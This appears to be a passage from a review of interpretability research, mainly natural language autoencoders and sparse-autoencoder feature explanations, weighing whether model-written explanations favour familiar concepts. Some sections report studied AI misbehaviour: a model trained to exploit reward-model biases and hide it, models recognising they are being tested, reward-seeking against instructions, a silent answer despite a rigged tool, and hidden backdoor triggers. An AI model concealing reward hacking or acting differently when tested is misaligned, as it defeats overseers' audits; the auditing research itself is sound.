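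This instability did not show in the average scores. The ten features with the highest detection or simulation scores in one random selection overlapped with the top ten in another about as much as expected by chance. Scores also changed with the source of the text, though some of that change may reflect real differences in how features behave, because a feature for computer code should behave differently on Wikipedia.

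Rewording an explanation affected its detection score less than its fuzzing score. The ICC for detection was 0.82 on Pythia and 0.93 on Apertus, but the ICC for fuzzing was only 0.24 and 0.27, so an explanation could gain or lose a good fuzzing score because of its wording. This makes the 2-point difference between Delphi and the SPAR agent hard to interpret, especially with 27 features.

A researcher who tests many candidate descriptions once each and keeps the one with the highest score may be choosing the luckiest one. Repeating the test with new examples, as van der Ben and colleagues recommend, reduces this problem. Random variation doesn't by itself favor familiar descriptions. Repetition doesn't correct a preference for broad labels, because a test that rarely includes near misses will favor them every time.

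### How an unusual description could win

Passages on which two descriptions disagree are the most useful for choosing between them. For the "so far" feature, a researcher could write 50 sentences with "thus far" and 50 with "to date", and run them through the network. If the feature were active on all of them, all 100 results would match the human label and contradict Delphi's. She should still report accuracy on ordinary text separately, because "so far" might account for nearly all of the feature's activity there.

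Running the text through the network also avoids asking a scorer to interpret a complicated sentence, although another language model usually must write the examples. Like InterpAgent, *SAEExplainer* (2026) compares texts written to activate the feature with texts written not to. It uses five of each, and the explanation passes if the first set has the higher average activation. Both descriptions of the "stop" feature would probably pass, since "the word 'stop'" could easily prompt one text containing "don't stop". The exact description would score higher only if the test included texts with "stop" in other contexts and the score reflected how many of the description's predictions were right.

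Features that mainly affect the output need a different test. Paulo and colleagues introduced intervention scoring, which evaluates the effects of changing a feature, and found that it explains features that other scores miss. Under this test, the expert who said that a feature anticipates words about applications could get credit for being right.

Researchers also need to check the scorer. They can test whether it uses the explanation at all by giving it a shuffled one, and whether it can apply the explanation by giving it a few passages whose answers follow directly from the wording. For instance, under the human explanation in the "so far" case, any passage containing "so far" should get a "yes". If the scorer fails this second test, a low score is little evidence that the explanation is wrong.

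Telling a scorer to prefer specific descriptions can create a different bias. Meng and colleagues use a rubric that gives the highest mark to a precise, nearly complete explanation and tells the judge to be conservative about vague terms such as "things". But it accepts a list only if the items describe one unified property. The "buffer" feature responds to a mixture of separation words and Buffy, so an accurate label could lose marks for listing both.

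## Cases where language models found what researchers had missed

The worry about narrowing would be weaker if language models had found patterns that people overlooked. A convincing example requires that people looked at the material without seeing the pattern, that a language model proposed it, and that a test that doesn't rely on the model's description confirmed it.

InterpAgent usefully corrected the label for the informal French feature, but the correction does not meet this standard. The earlier label also came from a language model, and a person reading the excerpts would probably have noticed at once that they were in French.

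### Features that had looked opaque

*Multi-shot AutoInterp* notes that earlier studies typically relied on one-shot explanations from people or models. Its agents, like InterpAgent, test their hypotheses about SAE features on new text and revise them. For hard-to-interpret features, the agents' explanations predicted activations 7.7 percent more accurately than those from current automated methods.

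One feature that at first looked opaque to the researchers turned out to be active on tokens that represent conceptual parallelism, in which a sentence sets two ideas side by side in matching roles, such as "the heart pumps blood and the lungs draw in air". These sentences need not share a topic or any vocabulary, so a reader looking for a common subject in the excerpts would find none. An agent could test for parallelism by writing one sentence that has it and another that uses similar words without it, then comparing the activations.

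This case nearly meets the standard, because people had already looked, an agent proposed the pattern, and the feature's activations on new text provided a check. The case would be stronger if researchers who had not seen the agent's experiments could use the explanation to predict activations on new text. The 7.7 percent gain is weaker evidence of discovery, because many small improvements in wording could produce it without revealing anything people had missed.

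*Multi-shot AutoInterp* concludes that some features people considered uninterpretable may just be hard to explain in one shot. The parallelism feature supports this because it was hard to recognize but takes only two words to name.

Grindrod (2026) gives a smaller example in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*. He examined four features that were active on the word "growing" in a sentence from *Moby-Dick*, each labelled once by a person and once by a language model. The person labelled one feature "Words predicting me/myself/I ?". The model's label covered first-person pronouns, actions and words for the passage of time, and Grindrod judged that the human label missed this subtlety.

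For another feature, the model's label described physical actions involving force or effort. Grindrod looked at the strongest activations and found verbs that go with parts of the body, as in "his knees flexed". The human label, "Physical/human-body-related verbs", was closer. No independent test supported either judgement, and Grindrod acknowledges that he picked the example because it was unusually clean.

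### From an activation to text and back

In these examples, someone has to choose a feature before a model can explain it. An NLA describes a whole activation, and nobody specifies what to look for. Other methods train a model to answer questions about activations, but they need examples where researchers already know the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues designed NLAs to avoid this requirement.

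An NLA consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives a fixed prompt with an instruction to describe a vector. The activation *h* replaces one token's embedding in that prompt, and the verbalizer generates an explanation *z*, which is four or five short passages long. The second, the reconstructor, keeps only the layers up to the one that produced *h*. It takes *z* as input and outputs *R*(*z*), an estimate of *h*.

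Training tries to minimize the average squared distance between the two,

*L* = average of ‖*h* − *R*(*z*)‖².

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − *L* / (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²),

where *h̄* is the average activation. If always guessing the average gave an error of 0.50 and the NLA's error was 0.15, the FVE would be 1 − 0.15/0.50, or 0.70. The NLAs for three Claude models reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

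An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never received an activation in place of a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read pieces of text and summarize what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one. The verbalizer learned to produce these summaries from activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce activations from the summaries. The FVE after this first stage was typically 0.3 to 0.4.

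The verbalizer then wrote several explanations of the same activation, and reinforcement learning made the ones that led to better reconstructions more likely. The reconstructor learned from the new explanations at the same time. A penalty kept the verbalizer from drifting too far from its initial way of writing.

The reconstruction loss doesn't favor familiar concepts, or even readable English. In some early runs without the summaries, the text became garbled while the FVE rose. The summaries and the penalty keep the explanations readable, so they are the most likely sources of any preference for familiar ideas.

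### The user who seemed to be Russian

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language for no obvious reason. In one transcript that ended in Russian, the NLA's explanations described the user as someone whose first language was really Russian. The references to Russian began before the word "vodka", the first plausible clue in the prompt. When the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still answered in Russian.

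Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then counted how often the explanations mentioned different languages in five transcripts where the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. In each one, the explanations mentioned the language of the reply well before the model used it, and almost never mentioned other foreign languages.

The researchers suspected that someone had translated Russian prompts in the training data into English but left the replies in Russian. A model trained on such pairs would learn to answer some English prompts in Russian, and could do so by picking up subtle signs of the user's native language. The researchers later found training data that matched this description.

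This is the best case from actual research. The NLA's text suggested that the model was fixated on the user's native language, people worked out what might have caused the fixation, and the faulty examples existed whether or not the text was accurate. It is less clear how hard anyone looked before using the NLA. A search of the training data for English prompts with Russian replies might have found the same examples. Retraining the model without them would also test more directly whether they caused the switching.

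Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that the idea would have been hard to find by asking questions, because nobody would have known to ask whether the model took the user for a Russian speaker. They also give more weight to an unprompted description, because a model that reads activations might guess yes when asked directly about Russian.

In their other well-known example, Claude plans a rhyme in advance. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model represented the rhyme "rabbit" before it began the next line. This doesn't count as a discovery, because earlier researchers had already found such planning in Claude Haiku 3.5 by other means, but the known answer makes the example a useful check on the method.

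### Secrets that researchers had planted

Researchers can also hide something in a model and see whether an explainer finds it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to exploit flaws in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. Its training text included documents about a fictional Oxford study that listed 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models. One was a preference for recipes that include chocolate. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

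An auditing agent, itself a language model, had to work out why the model behaved oddly. Anthropic reports that agents with an NLA but no access to the training data succeeded 12 to 15 percent of the time. Without an NLA, they succeeded less than 3 percent of the time, even with other interpretability tools. SAEs did not reliably help, with or without the training data. They revealed features for individual biases, such as a bias toward chocolate in recipes, but not the idea that connected these biases, which was exploiting a reward model.

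Researchers had planted the answer, so the independent confirmation is as strong as it can be. But the result shows that agents with other tools usually missed the answer, not that people did. Agents with NLAs also failed at least 85 percent of the time and did not find significantly more of the individual behaviors. When agents could search only the early training text, which contained the fictional study, searching worked well and the NLA added nothing.

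The NLA's starting point also complicates the comparison with SAEs. Neither the NLA nor the SAE trained on the invented documents, but the NLA began as a copy of the model that had learned from them. Its explanations might therefore draw on information about the study in the verbalizer's own weights, as in the experiments by Li and colleagues, where verbalizers reported facts that the other model hadn't learned. This may not matter to an auditor, since the secret is real either way, but it does matter to anyone who wants to know what the activation contained.

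The difference between layers is some evidence that the activation did contribute. NLAs for a later layer mentioned particular biases but not reward models, which agrees with earlier work that found no feature for reward-model bias in the later layers.

Tests with secret words use an answer that the verbalizer did not learn in training. Researchers fine-tune a model to hint at a word such as "moon" without using it, then apply a verbalizer that they trained on the original model. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the explanations contained the secret word at 14 to 27 percent of positions, across 12 fine-tuned models. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found that explanations mentioned the word most often at the start of the model's reply, before it had given any hints, which suggests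 that the verbalizer was not mainly inferring the word from them.

In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) had the verbalizer describe the difference between the fine-tuned model's activations and the original's. This recovered the secret word for most of the models. The method could be a good way to look for unexpected effects of training, because the subtraction removes much of what the two models have in common. So far, however, the hidden item has been a single ordinary word, which a verbalizer can easily write.

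Bazzani and Mossing also tested information that nobody had planted. They asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to infer the age group of bloggers, the historical period of book excerpts and the native language of people who had written essays in English. They used 32 wordings, giving the model either the text or an NLA's descriptions of its activations on that text. Qwen was more accurate with the descriptions than with the text for almost every wording.

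The NLA thus revealed information that was in Qwen's activations but not in its direct answers. However, Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the text alone, so a stronger model had little need for the NLA. The researchers also chose the attributes and possible answers in advance, so this tested whether the NLA could recover known categories.

### Whether a description that rebuilds the activation is true

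A good reconstruction shows that an explanation contains enough information to identify an activation, but Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that it doesn't show whether the explanation correctly describes what the activation does. In their example, an NLA's explanation is that a state is active on words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the list of words, in which case deleting the claim about softening bad news wouldn't affect the reconstruction score. A false claim, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would lower the score only if its wording moved the reconstruction away from the original activation.

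Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had tested a version of this by deleting individual claims about the input text. Removing true claims harmed the reconstruction more than removing false ones, and removing false claims related to the text harmed it more than removing unrelated false ones, though both trends were noisy. Šekrst and Geld reply that a measure of closeness would produce the same result, since true claims about the text tend to be the closest to it. The test didn't include claims about the model's reasoning, where a wrong explanation would matter most.

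The rate of false claims also stayed roughly flat during training while the reconstructions improved. If accurate reconstruction required true claims, the rate should have fallen. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) therefore judges the truth of each claim about the activation separately from how well the whole explanation reconstructs it.

Editing an explanation is a better test, because the edit should change the model's behavior in a predictable way. In the rhyme example, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the explanation. They passed both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two results to the model's activation at the end of the first line. When they added it at sufficient strength, the model stopped using "rabbit" as the rhyme, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common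 endings. The method worked about half the time, and some of the endings were incoherent.

Perhaps adding anything related to mice would make a model write "mouse". A second experiment partly addresses this possibility. Claude Opus 4.6 was supposed to give an odd number, but its instructions revealed that even numbers would earn a reward, and it almost always gave an even one. The researchers edited the explanation to say that even numbers would earn a penalty. The edit named no particular number, but the resulting change in the activation made odd answers more common than a random change did. The original behavior was fragile, and the setup did not seem to replicate on Anthropic's public service.

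Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the explanation captured what the model believed about its reward. Šekrst and Geld accept that the state influences the choice, but point out that the state could be a representation of the instructions or a tendency toward a certain output instead of a belief. The experiment supports the NLA's account of what information the state carries, but leaves open which psychological term, if any, fits it.

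Šekrst and Geld also object to the advice to treat an NLA's explanation as a hypothesis and check it by other methods. Researchers can do this for ordinary behavior, but nobody planted the hidden goal in a deployed model, so auditors may be unable to check an explanation when they most need to. In the language-switching case, researchers found evidence in the training data, but an auditor can't count on finding any.

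### When a familiar motive may be the wrong description

The most serious concern about familiarity is that an NLA may describe an unfamiliar computation as an ordinary human motive. This is plausible because its training starts with summaries Claude writes when asked to imagine what another model is thinking about. The prompt also suggests kinds of features to consider, such as the genre of the text or the next step in an argument. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases. They report that the style of the summaries, with short paragraphs under topic headings, persists throughout training. Some of Claude's habits about which ideas to mention may persist too, though the reconstruction reward could correct those that don't fit the activations.

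Researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 a calculator rigged to return 492 when the right answer was 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. Some of the NLA's explanations referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. Explanations of earlier activations indicated that the model had already computed 491 before using the tool. A reader looking for signs of dishonesty might have stopped at the references to deception and missed this.

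The researchers checked this with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each feature contributes to an output. A feature for numbers ending in 91, computed from the question, contributed more to the answer than a feature for numbers ending in 92, which came from the tool. They concluded that the model had registered the mismatch but had not planned to deceive anyone. The NLA's output had included both the misleading motive and the better explanation, and the researchers needed both the position of the claims and a separate method to choose between them. The case is incomplete as a discovery because there is no sign that people had tried and failed to explain the behavior.

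It is harder to check whether models detect that they are being tested. Anthropic found signs of this in NLA explanations 26 percent of the time on problems from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding test, and less than 1 percent of the time on ordinary conversations from users who had agreed to share their data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also made test prompts more realistic, and altered activations to strengthen or weaken the model's representation of being tested. The NLA's reports generally changed in the expected direction, although several of the differences produced by the more realistic prompts were small enough to be noise.

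Something in the activations must distinguish tests from ordinary use. But Šekrst and Geld point out that a state that tracked artificial wording or the formatting of test questions would respond to these changes in much the same way. "The model thinks this is a test" might be a familiar description of a state that only tracks whether a prompt is laid out like an exam.

The controls show a small sign of confusion. The NLA measure flagged two of 50 coding conversations from ordinary use as showing awareness of a test, and both were about designing evaluations, so the topic alone may have triggered the flag. Researchers could separate the explanations by collecting genuine requests written in a stilted exam format and tests written like casual messages. If the NLA measure flagged the genuine requests but not the disguised tests, the simpler description would be better, at least if the model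 could tell the disguised tests from genuine requests by some other means.

An NLA's claims about what caused a model's behavior may be especially weak. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen multiple-choice questions in which a mark had always indicated the right answer, then put the mark beside a wrong one. The NLA's explanations had to show whether the mark caused Qwen's mistake or Qwen would have made it anyway. Scores did not improve after the first 100 rounds of training, or with any of the researchers' changes to the method. Bazzani and Mossing cite Karvonen and colleagues (2026), who found that NLAs were no better than reading the transcript at predicting whether a change to the prompt would change a model's behavior. Activations may contain little information about what a model would have done in other circumstances. If so, a confident account of the model's reasons would have to be based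 on something other than its activations.

### Themes, details and vague descriptions

Most false claims in NLA explanations are related to the text. If the text is about a historical dynasty, for example, an explanation may name a king the text doesn't mention. Claims about the general theme are more reliable than claims about details, and claims that recur across several tokens are more likely to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore advise reading the explanations for themes.

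Trusting only the themes of a description is a reasonable way to avoid invented details, but it may hide unusual features. If a feature responds to month names only in formal event announcements, a reader who trusts only themes would keep "dates" and lose the formal setting, which is the less familiar part. Checking which details recur across descriptions would help, unless the verbalizer repeats the same mistake.

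Training an NLA to avoid false claims can have a similar effect. Bazzani and Mossing used a language model to penalize such claims during training. One source text described a Korean language event with Cornell gift cards as prizes. The ordinary NLA placed the event at the wrong universities. An NLA trained with the penalty throughout avoided this mistake by writing "Academic event or presentation announcement involving Korean language or cultural participation". This description is less likely to be false but much broader, and across many texts the explanations became vaguer as training went on.

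Applying the penalty only during a short final phase worked better. It made checkable claims substantially more accurate and raised the judge's vagueness rating only from 3.2 to 3.6. So the pressure toward broad descriptions depends partly on how researchers train the explainer, and they can reduce it.

### Unexpected findings in ordinary words

Researchers did not expect to find conceptual parallelism, a model taking a user for a Russian speaker, or a model computing an answer before the tool replied, but each finding is easy to describe in English. These cases are evidence against the claim that language models only return hypotheses researchers already had. They provide little evidence about unnamed features, because people recognized each finding by reading and understanding a description.

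An NLA's explanation has more room than a short label to describe something unusual, and its meaning seems to carry information. Paraphrasing the explanations or translating them into French reduced the FVE only slightly, but removing contradictions or condensing the text to two or three sentences reduced it substantially. An awkward explanation may therefore preserve information that a tidy summary would lose, even if the summary is easier to search and remember.

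But an explanation with a high FVE can still leave out an unusual feature. If the feature accounted for 1 percent of the variance in the activations, omitting it would lower the FVE by only about 0.01. Bazzani and Mossing found that explanations became less informative about the historical period of a text, and about the method the model used to solve math problems, even as reconstruction kept improving. They suggest that training may replace such information with details that improve reconstruction more.

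*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a related result from Chalnev, who independently developed a similar method. The explanations were specific enough to identify the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7 percent of the time. But linear probes, simple classifiers that read activations directly, classified the same activations better. Evidently, some useful information was either lost when the activations were put into words or kept in a form that was hard to use.

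Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that a model may be unable to put some information into words at all. For example, a model with a hidden trigger for bad behavior may be unable to describe the trigger, even when other techniques can detect it. The researchers don't know how common this is, and it hasn't been an obstacle in their audits so far. But an audit that relied on explanations alone might not reveal such an obstacle.

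The part of the activation that *R* fails to rebuild from the text, *h* − *R*(*z*), is a natural place to look for unnamed features. Much of it may be noise or the result of incomplete training, since the FVE was still rising slowly with more training. But if the same direction kept appearing there, researchers could test it as they would an SAE feature that seems alien.

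## When statistics choose the pattern and the model only names it

In an NLA, the same language model determines both what an explanation mentions and how it is worded, so a preference for familiar ideas could affect either. Some researchers separate the two. An unsupervised method, which learns from unlabeled data, first finds candidate patterns. A statistical test then selects the ones that predict some outcome, and a language model describes only those. A preference for familiar ideas can still distort a pattern's name, but it can't affect which patterns the test selects.

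### From headlines to hypotheses

*Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (2025) introduced a method of this kind called HypotheSAEs. One example uses experiments by the website Upworthy, which randomly showed readers different headlines for the same article and recorded the clicks. Movva, Peng and colleagues collected about 14,000 pairs of headlines and looked for what distinguished the headline with more clicks in each pair.

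In the first step, an existing model converts each headline into an embedding, here a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning. Movva and colleagues trained two SAEs with a total of 288 features on these embeddings. This step uses no information about clicks.

The second step selects features with lasso, a form of regression that drops weak predictors. For an outcome *y* on a numerical scale, such as a restaurant rating, lasso finds the coefficients *β* that minimize

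(1/*N*) × Σ (*yᵢ* − *zᵢ* · *β*)² + *λ* × Σ |*βⱼ*|,

where *zᵢ* lists the feature activations for text *i*. The first term measures prediction error. The second penalizes every nonzero coefficient, which pushes the coefficients of weak predictors to exactly zero. For headlines, the researchers used the yes-or-no version of this method on the difference in activations between the two headlines in each pair. They adjusted *λ* until 20 features remained, none of which had a name yet.

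In the third step, GPT-4o compared ten headlines that activated a feature strongly with ten that activated it weakly, and named a concept that set the first group apart. For one feature, the first group included a headline about a dog rescue that ended in "A Big Surprise" and one about a girl who stunned people. GPT-4o named this feature "mentions being surprised or shocked". It wrote three names for each feature, and the researchers kept the one that best separated strongly activating texts from weakly activating ones.

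They then tested the names on new headlines. GPT-4o mini marked which headlines fitted each name, and they used a regression to check whether these marks predicted clicks. Of the 20 names, 15 passed. Surprise was associated with more clicks, while environmental issues and questions addressed to the reader were associated with fewer.

Movva and colleagues also proved how accurate a name must be to keep a feature's predictive power. Let *Z* be 1 when the feature is active and 0 otherwise, and let *Y* be an outcome between 0 and 1. The feature's separation score is

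*S*(*Z*) = |E[*Y* | *Z* = 1] − E[*Y* | *Z* = 0]|,

the difference in average outcome between texts that activate the feature and texts that don't. If *Ẑ* is 1 when the name fits a text, then

*S*(*Ẑ*) ≥ *S*(*Z*) − (1 − min(precision, recall)) / min(P[*Ẑ* = 0], P[*Z* = 0]).

Precision is the share of texts fitting the name that activate the feature, and recall is the share of texts activating the feature that fit the name. Suppose a feature is active on 5 percent of texts and has a separation of 0.30. A name with precision and recall of 0.9 could lose at most 0.1/0.95, or about 0.11, of that separation, leaving at least 0.19. At 0.6, the possible loss is 0.42, which is more than the feature's separation, so the proof no longer guarantees any. Most of the successful headline hypotheses had separations between 0.09 and 0.16, so even a good name could in theory lose all of its separation. The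 test on new headlines is therefore better evidence than the proof.

### Compared with asking a model for ideas

HypotheSAEs produced many more successful hypotheses than HypoGeniC, a method that shows a language model labeled examples and asks it what distinguishes them. Two other methods in the comparison, BERTopic and NLParam, find patterns numerically and then have a language model name them. BERTopic groups similar texts, and NLParam trains a small network to predict the outcome. Each method proposed 20 hypotheses about headlines, 20 about restaurant reviews and 20 about which party a speaker in the US Congress belonged to. The table shows how many remained significant predictors on new data when a regression included all 20 at once.

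| Method | Headlines | Reviews | Speeches | Total of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | 15 | 15 | 15 | 45 |
| NLParam | 5 | 11 | 8 | 24 |
| BERTopic | 1 | 12 | 10 | 23 |
| HypoGeniC | 3 | 12 | 5 | 20 |

NLParam and BERTopic barely beat the direct method, so finding patterns before naming them isn't enough by itself. To test what the SAE added, Movva and colleagues applied lasso to the raw embeddings instead and kept the rest of their procedure. Only 30 of the 60 hypotheses were significant.

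GPT-4o wrote the names in both versions, but they tended to be more generic without the SAE. Generic labels may therefore come partly from features that mix several patterns, not only from the explainer's tendencies.

The comparison with HypoGeniC has some weaknesses. HypoGeniC used GPT-4o mini to propose hypotheses, whereas HypotheSAEs used GPT-4o to write the names, so giving HypoGeniC a stronger model might narrow the gap. HypoGeniC also used only 20,000 of the 200,000 training reviews and 20,000 of the 114,000 speech excerpts, because it has to check its hypotheses against every example. Even so, it cost about $11 on the speeches, compared with $1.29 for HypotheSAEs.

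The number of significant hypotheses can also overstate how many different ideas a method finds. Three of the HypotheSAEs hypotheses for restaurant reviews were about rude or aggressive staff, criticism of the staff's attitude, and rude or unprofessional staff or managers. On the same reviews, HypoGeniC's hypotheses together predicted ratings slightly better, with an *R*² of 0.78 against 0.76, but one of its best predictors, "expresses disappointment with the overall dining experience", practically restates a low rating. HypotheSAEs found more specific complaints, such as food poisoning and dishonest business practices.

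Three outside researchers in computational social science rated the significant hypotheses about headlines and speeches without knowing which method had produced them. By majority vote, they judged 24 of the 30 hypotheses from HypotheSAEs helpful and 29 clear enough to apply. Twenty-three met both standards, compared with seven from BERTopic, the next best method.

### Whether the hypotheses were new

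To judge novelty, Movva and colleagues checked whether their hypotheses improved predictions based on earlier research. For the speeches, an earlier study had listed 300 short phrases typical of Republicans or Democrats. The phrases alone gave an AUC of 0.61, and adding 33 significant hypotheses raised it to 0.74. Twenty-eight of the 33 still predicted party when the regression controlled for the phrases. For the headlines, they compared their 15 hypotheses with five from an earlier study that had used a language model. All 15 remained significant, and the AUC rose from 0.59 to 0.70.

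This shows that the hypotheses contain information missing from the earlier lists, but it doesn't show that the ideas were new. Two of the 15 significant hypotheses in the main test on speeches were that Republicans discuss illegal immigration more often and that Democrats criticize tax breaks for the wealthy. Most people who follow American politics could have guessed both.

In *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, a review of economics research, Liang (2025) describes the hypotheses as "more intuitive than surprising". She sees the method as valuable because it gives researchers a more systematic way to turn statistical patterns into hypotheses they can test.

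Her criticism could apply to any of the three steps. The SAE might contain mostly ordinary concepts, or GPT-4o might describe odd patterns in ordinary terms. Or readers may click on headlines for ordinary reasons, in which case intuitive hypotheses are correct.

Findings can also seem obvious only in hindsight. The outside raters judged whether each hypothesis was helpful and clear, but not whether they would have predicted it. A better test of surprise would show experts both confirmed and failed hypotheses and ask them to identify which were confirmed. If they did no better than chance, it would be wrong to call the results "intuitive".

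Liang also describes a study by Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024) in which people did the naming. An algorithm learned to predict from a defendant's mugshot whether a judge would order detention. The researchers generated pairs of artificial faces that differed mainly in the predicted likelihood of detention, and asked people to describe the difference. They then repeated this with faces that did not differ in the first trait people had named. People named two traits in all, "well-groomed" and "heavy-faced", and judges were more likely to release defendants who had them.

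"Heavy-faced" is an unusual phrase, and a language model might have chosen a more common one. Liang raises the related possibility that existing knowledge limits language models' explanations because the models learn from existing literature. She leaves this question to future experiments. One way to test it would be to give the same pairs of faces to people and to language models.

### Known and unknown concepts

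Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that SAEs are better suited to discovering unknown concepts than to working with known ones. By "unknown" they mean that the researcher can't say in advance which concept will answer her question. The concept may still be familiar. Everyone knows what surprise is, for instance, but a researcher may not know that it predicts clicks. Their argument is therefore more about unexpected uses of ordinary concepts than about features that have no name.

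They developed this position in response to disappointing results for SAEs. Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) tested classifiers on 113 tasks that involved detecting known concepts, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers using SAE features did no better than those using the original activations. Wu and colleagues (2025) ran a test with 500 concepts, in which four simpler methods beat the SAE at detection. Prompting and fine-tuning also beat it at making a model's answers include a chosen concept.

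Peng and colleagues point out that an SAE's reconstruction contains less information than the activation it reconstructs. A researcher who already has labeled examples of a concept is therefore better off training a classifier on the activation. If she doesn't know which concept matters, she has no examples to label, but she can search the SAE's features for candidates. The SAE's errors also do less harm in discovery, because once she has the hypothesis that surprise attracts clicks, she can label surprising headlines without the SAE, including any that its feature missed.

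Their main positive examples are HypotheSAEs and a study by Lindsey and colleagues (2025), which used a method closely related to SAEs to examine how a language model does arithmetic. While the model computed 36 + 59, one active feature represented a units digit of 5 and another sums of roughly 40 plus roughly 50. Together these gave 95, though few people would have listed this combination of features in advance.

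Peng and colleagues acknowledge two objections. Some researchers may think the most important problems involve known concepts, such as preventing a particular kind of answer. The distinction may also be too sharp, because some recent studies report good results for SAEs with known concepts as well. The same five researchers also wrote the HypotheSAEs paper, so one of their two main examples is their own work.

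The audit of the Claude model with planted biases is harder to reconcile with their position, because the auditors were looking for something unknown and the SAEs revealed only individual biases, not what connected them. A list of separate concepts may be enough when one concept predicts the outcome, but not when the answer is a relationship among many concepts.

### Comparing what different models write

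Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, used an SAE to find how one language model's answers differ from those of others. They ran the answers through Llama 3.3 70B and recorded which of its SAE features were active in each. If a feature is active in 60 percent of one model's answers, and the highest share for any other model is 40 percent, the difference is 20 percentage points.

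One comparison used answers from Grok-4 and nine other models to the same 1,000 prompts. The SAE results suggested that Grok-4 clarifies ambiguities more often, and a language model that checked the answers confirmed a difference of 20 points. For example, when a riddle described a carton of eggs and then asked about a basket, Grok-4 pointed out that the riddle had not mentioned a basket earlier.

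For comparison, Jiang and colleagues had a language model read corresponding answers, propose differences and then summarize or group them. When there were several models to compare, the SAE's hypotheses passed the check more often and covered more of what distinguished the model being studied. With only two sets of answers, the two approaches performed about equally well. Having the language model read the answers directly cost two to eight times as much as using the SAE.

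The SAE's hypotheses also tended to be more specific, such as "asking clarifying question", while the language model proposed broad qualities such as "flawed reasoning". This is some evidence that language models lean toward general ideas when they propose hypotheses directly. But the SAE method also used a language model for part of the selection. After counting picked out 200 features, the model read their labels and summarized the most significant and interesting differences in at most ten hypotheses. An unusual feature could therefore rank highly in the counts and still not appear in the final list.

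Jiang and colleagues' search for features that occur together relies less on a language model. It uses normalized pointwise mutual information:

NPMI(*i*, *j*) = log[*p*(*i*, *j*) / (*p*(*i*) *p*(*j*))] / −log *p*(*i*, *j*),

where *p*(*i*, *j*) is the share of documents in which both features are active. The result is 0 if the features are independent and 1 if they always occur together. If each feature is active in 10 percent of documents and both are active in 8 percent, the NPMI is 0.82.

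The researchers hid ten artificial texts among 990 ordinary ones. Some combined Croatian with many emojis, for example. The SAE method recovered the planted combinations, but a language model that read all 1,000 texts found them only sometimes, depending on the order of the texts.

In 10,000 of the training examples for Tulu-3, an open language model, the same method found that features for math, lists and mathematical notation in the prompts often occurred with a feature for "hope" in the responses. Many of the responses to math problems contained the phrase "I hope it is correct". Tulu-3 had learned to use the phrase, especially for problems with several parts and a named character, and sometimes used it in answers to coding questions too. A language model searching the same data did not find the connection between math and "hope".

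The phrase came from a formatting instruction that Tulu-3's developers had given to the model that generated the examples, but it is unclear whether they wanted Tulu-3 to learn the phrase. Counting is still useful here, because a researcher looking for flaws in math data would probably not think to search for "hope".

Names still affected this search in one way. To remove obvious pairs such as "dog" and "pet", Jiang and colleagues discarded features whose labels had similar meanings. If an explainer mistakenly gave two different features similar labels, a real connection between them would disappear from the results.

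### What the dictionary leaves out

The statistical test can select only from the features that the SAE has learned. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) states this explicitly for an SAE already trained on other text. In effect, that training generated the hypotheses before anyone chose a question to study.

Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the training data affects which hypotheses their method can find. Their SAE was trained on chatbot conversations, and it worked better for searching chatbot answers and similar text than for searching other kinds. Goodfire, the company that made the SAE, had also removed many features it considered harmful, which may explain why the researchers found descriptions for only 61,521 of the 65,536 features. Because of this filtering, anyone using such an SAE to look for harmful behavior could miss it, even with a perfect explainer.

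Training a new SAE on the texts under study avoids some of these problems, but the number of features it learns still matters. Movva and colleagues explain that a very small SAE for restaurant reviews might have one feature for any mention of price, while a larger one might have separate features for high and low prices. If high prices lower ratings and low prices raise them, the single feature might predict nothing, and lasso would drop it.

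For headlines, this stage lost more predictive information than any other. Predictions from the full set of SAE features had an AUC 0.08 lower than those from the original embeddings, and a larger SAE did not help. The lost information may include patterns that are hard to name, but it may equally include ordinary patterns too rare to learn from about 14,000 pairs. SAE training and lasso both favor frequent patterns in the data. This differs from familiarity bias, because a pattern unfamiliar to people can still be frequent in one collection of text.

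### When a bad name hides a good pattern

A feature can predict an outcome even when its name does not. Movva and colleagues had GPT-4o write ten names for each of 20 predictive features in the restaurant reviews. One name, "mentions disputes or issues related to billing or refunds", predicted ratings with an *R*² of 0.10. A more generic name for the same feature, about the restaurant trying to respond to a problem or complaint, had an *R*² of only 0.003, which was not significant. A researcher given only the second name would have missed the relationship.

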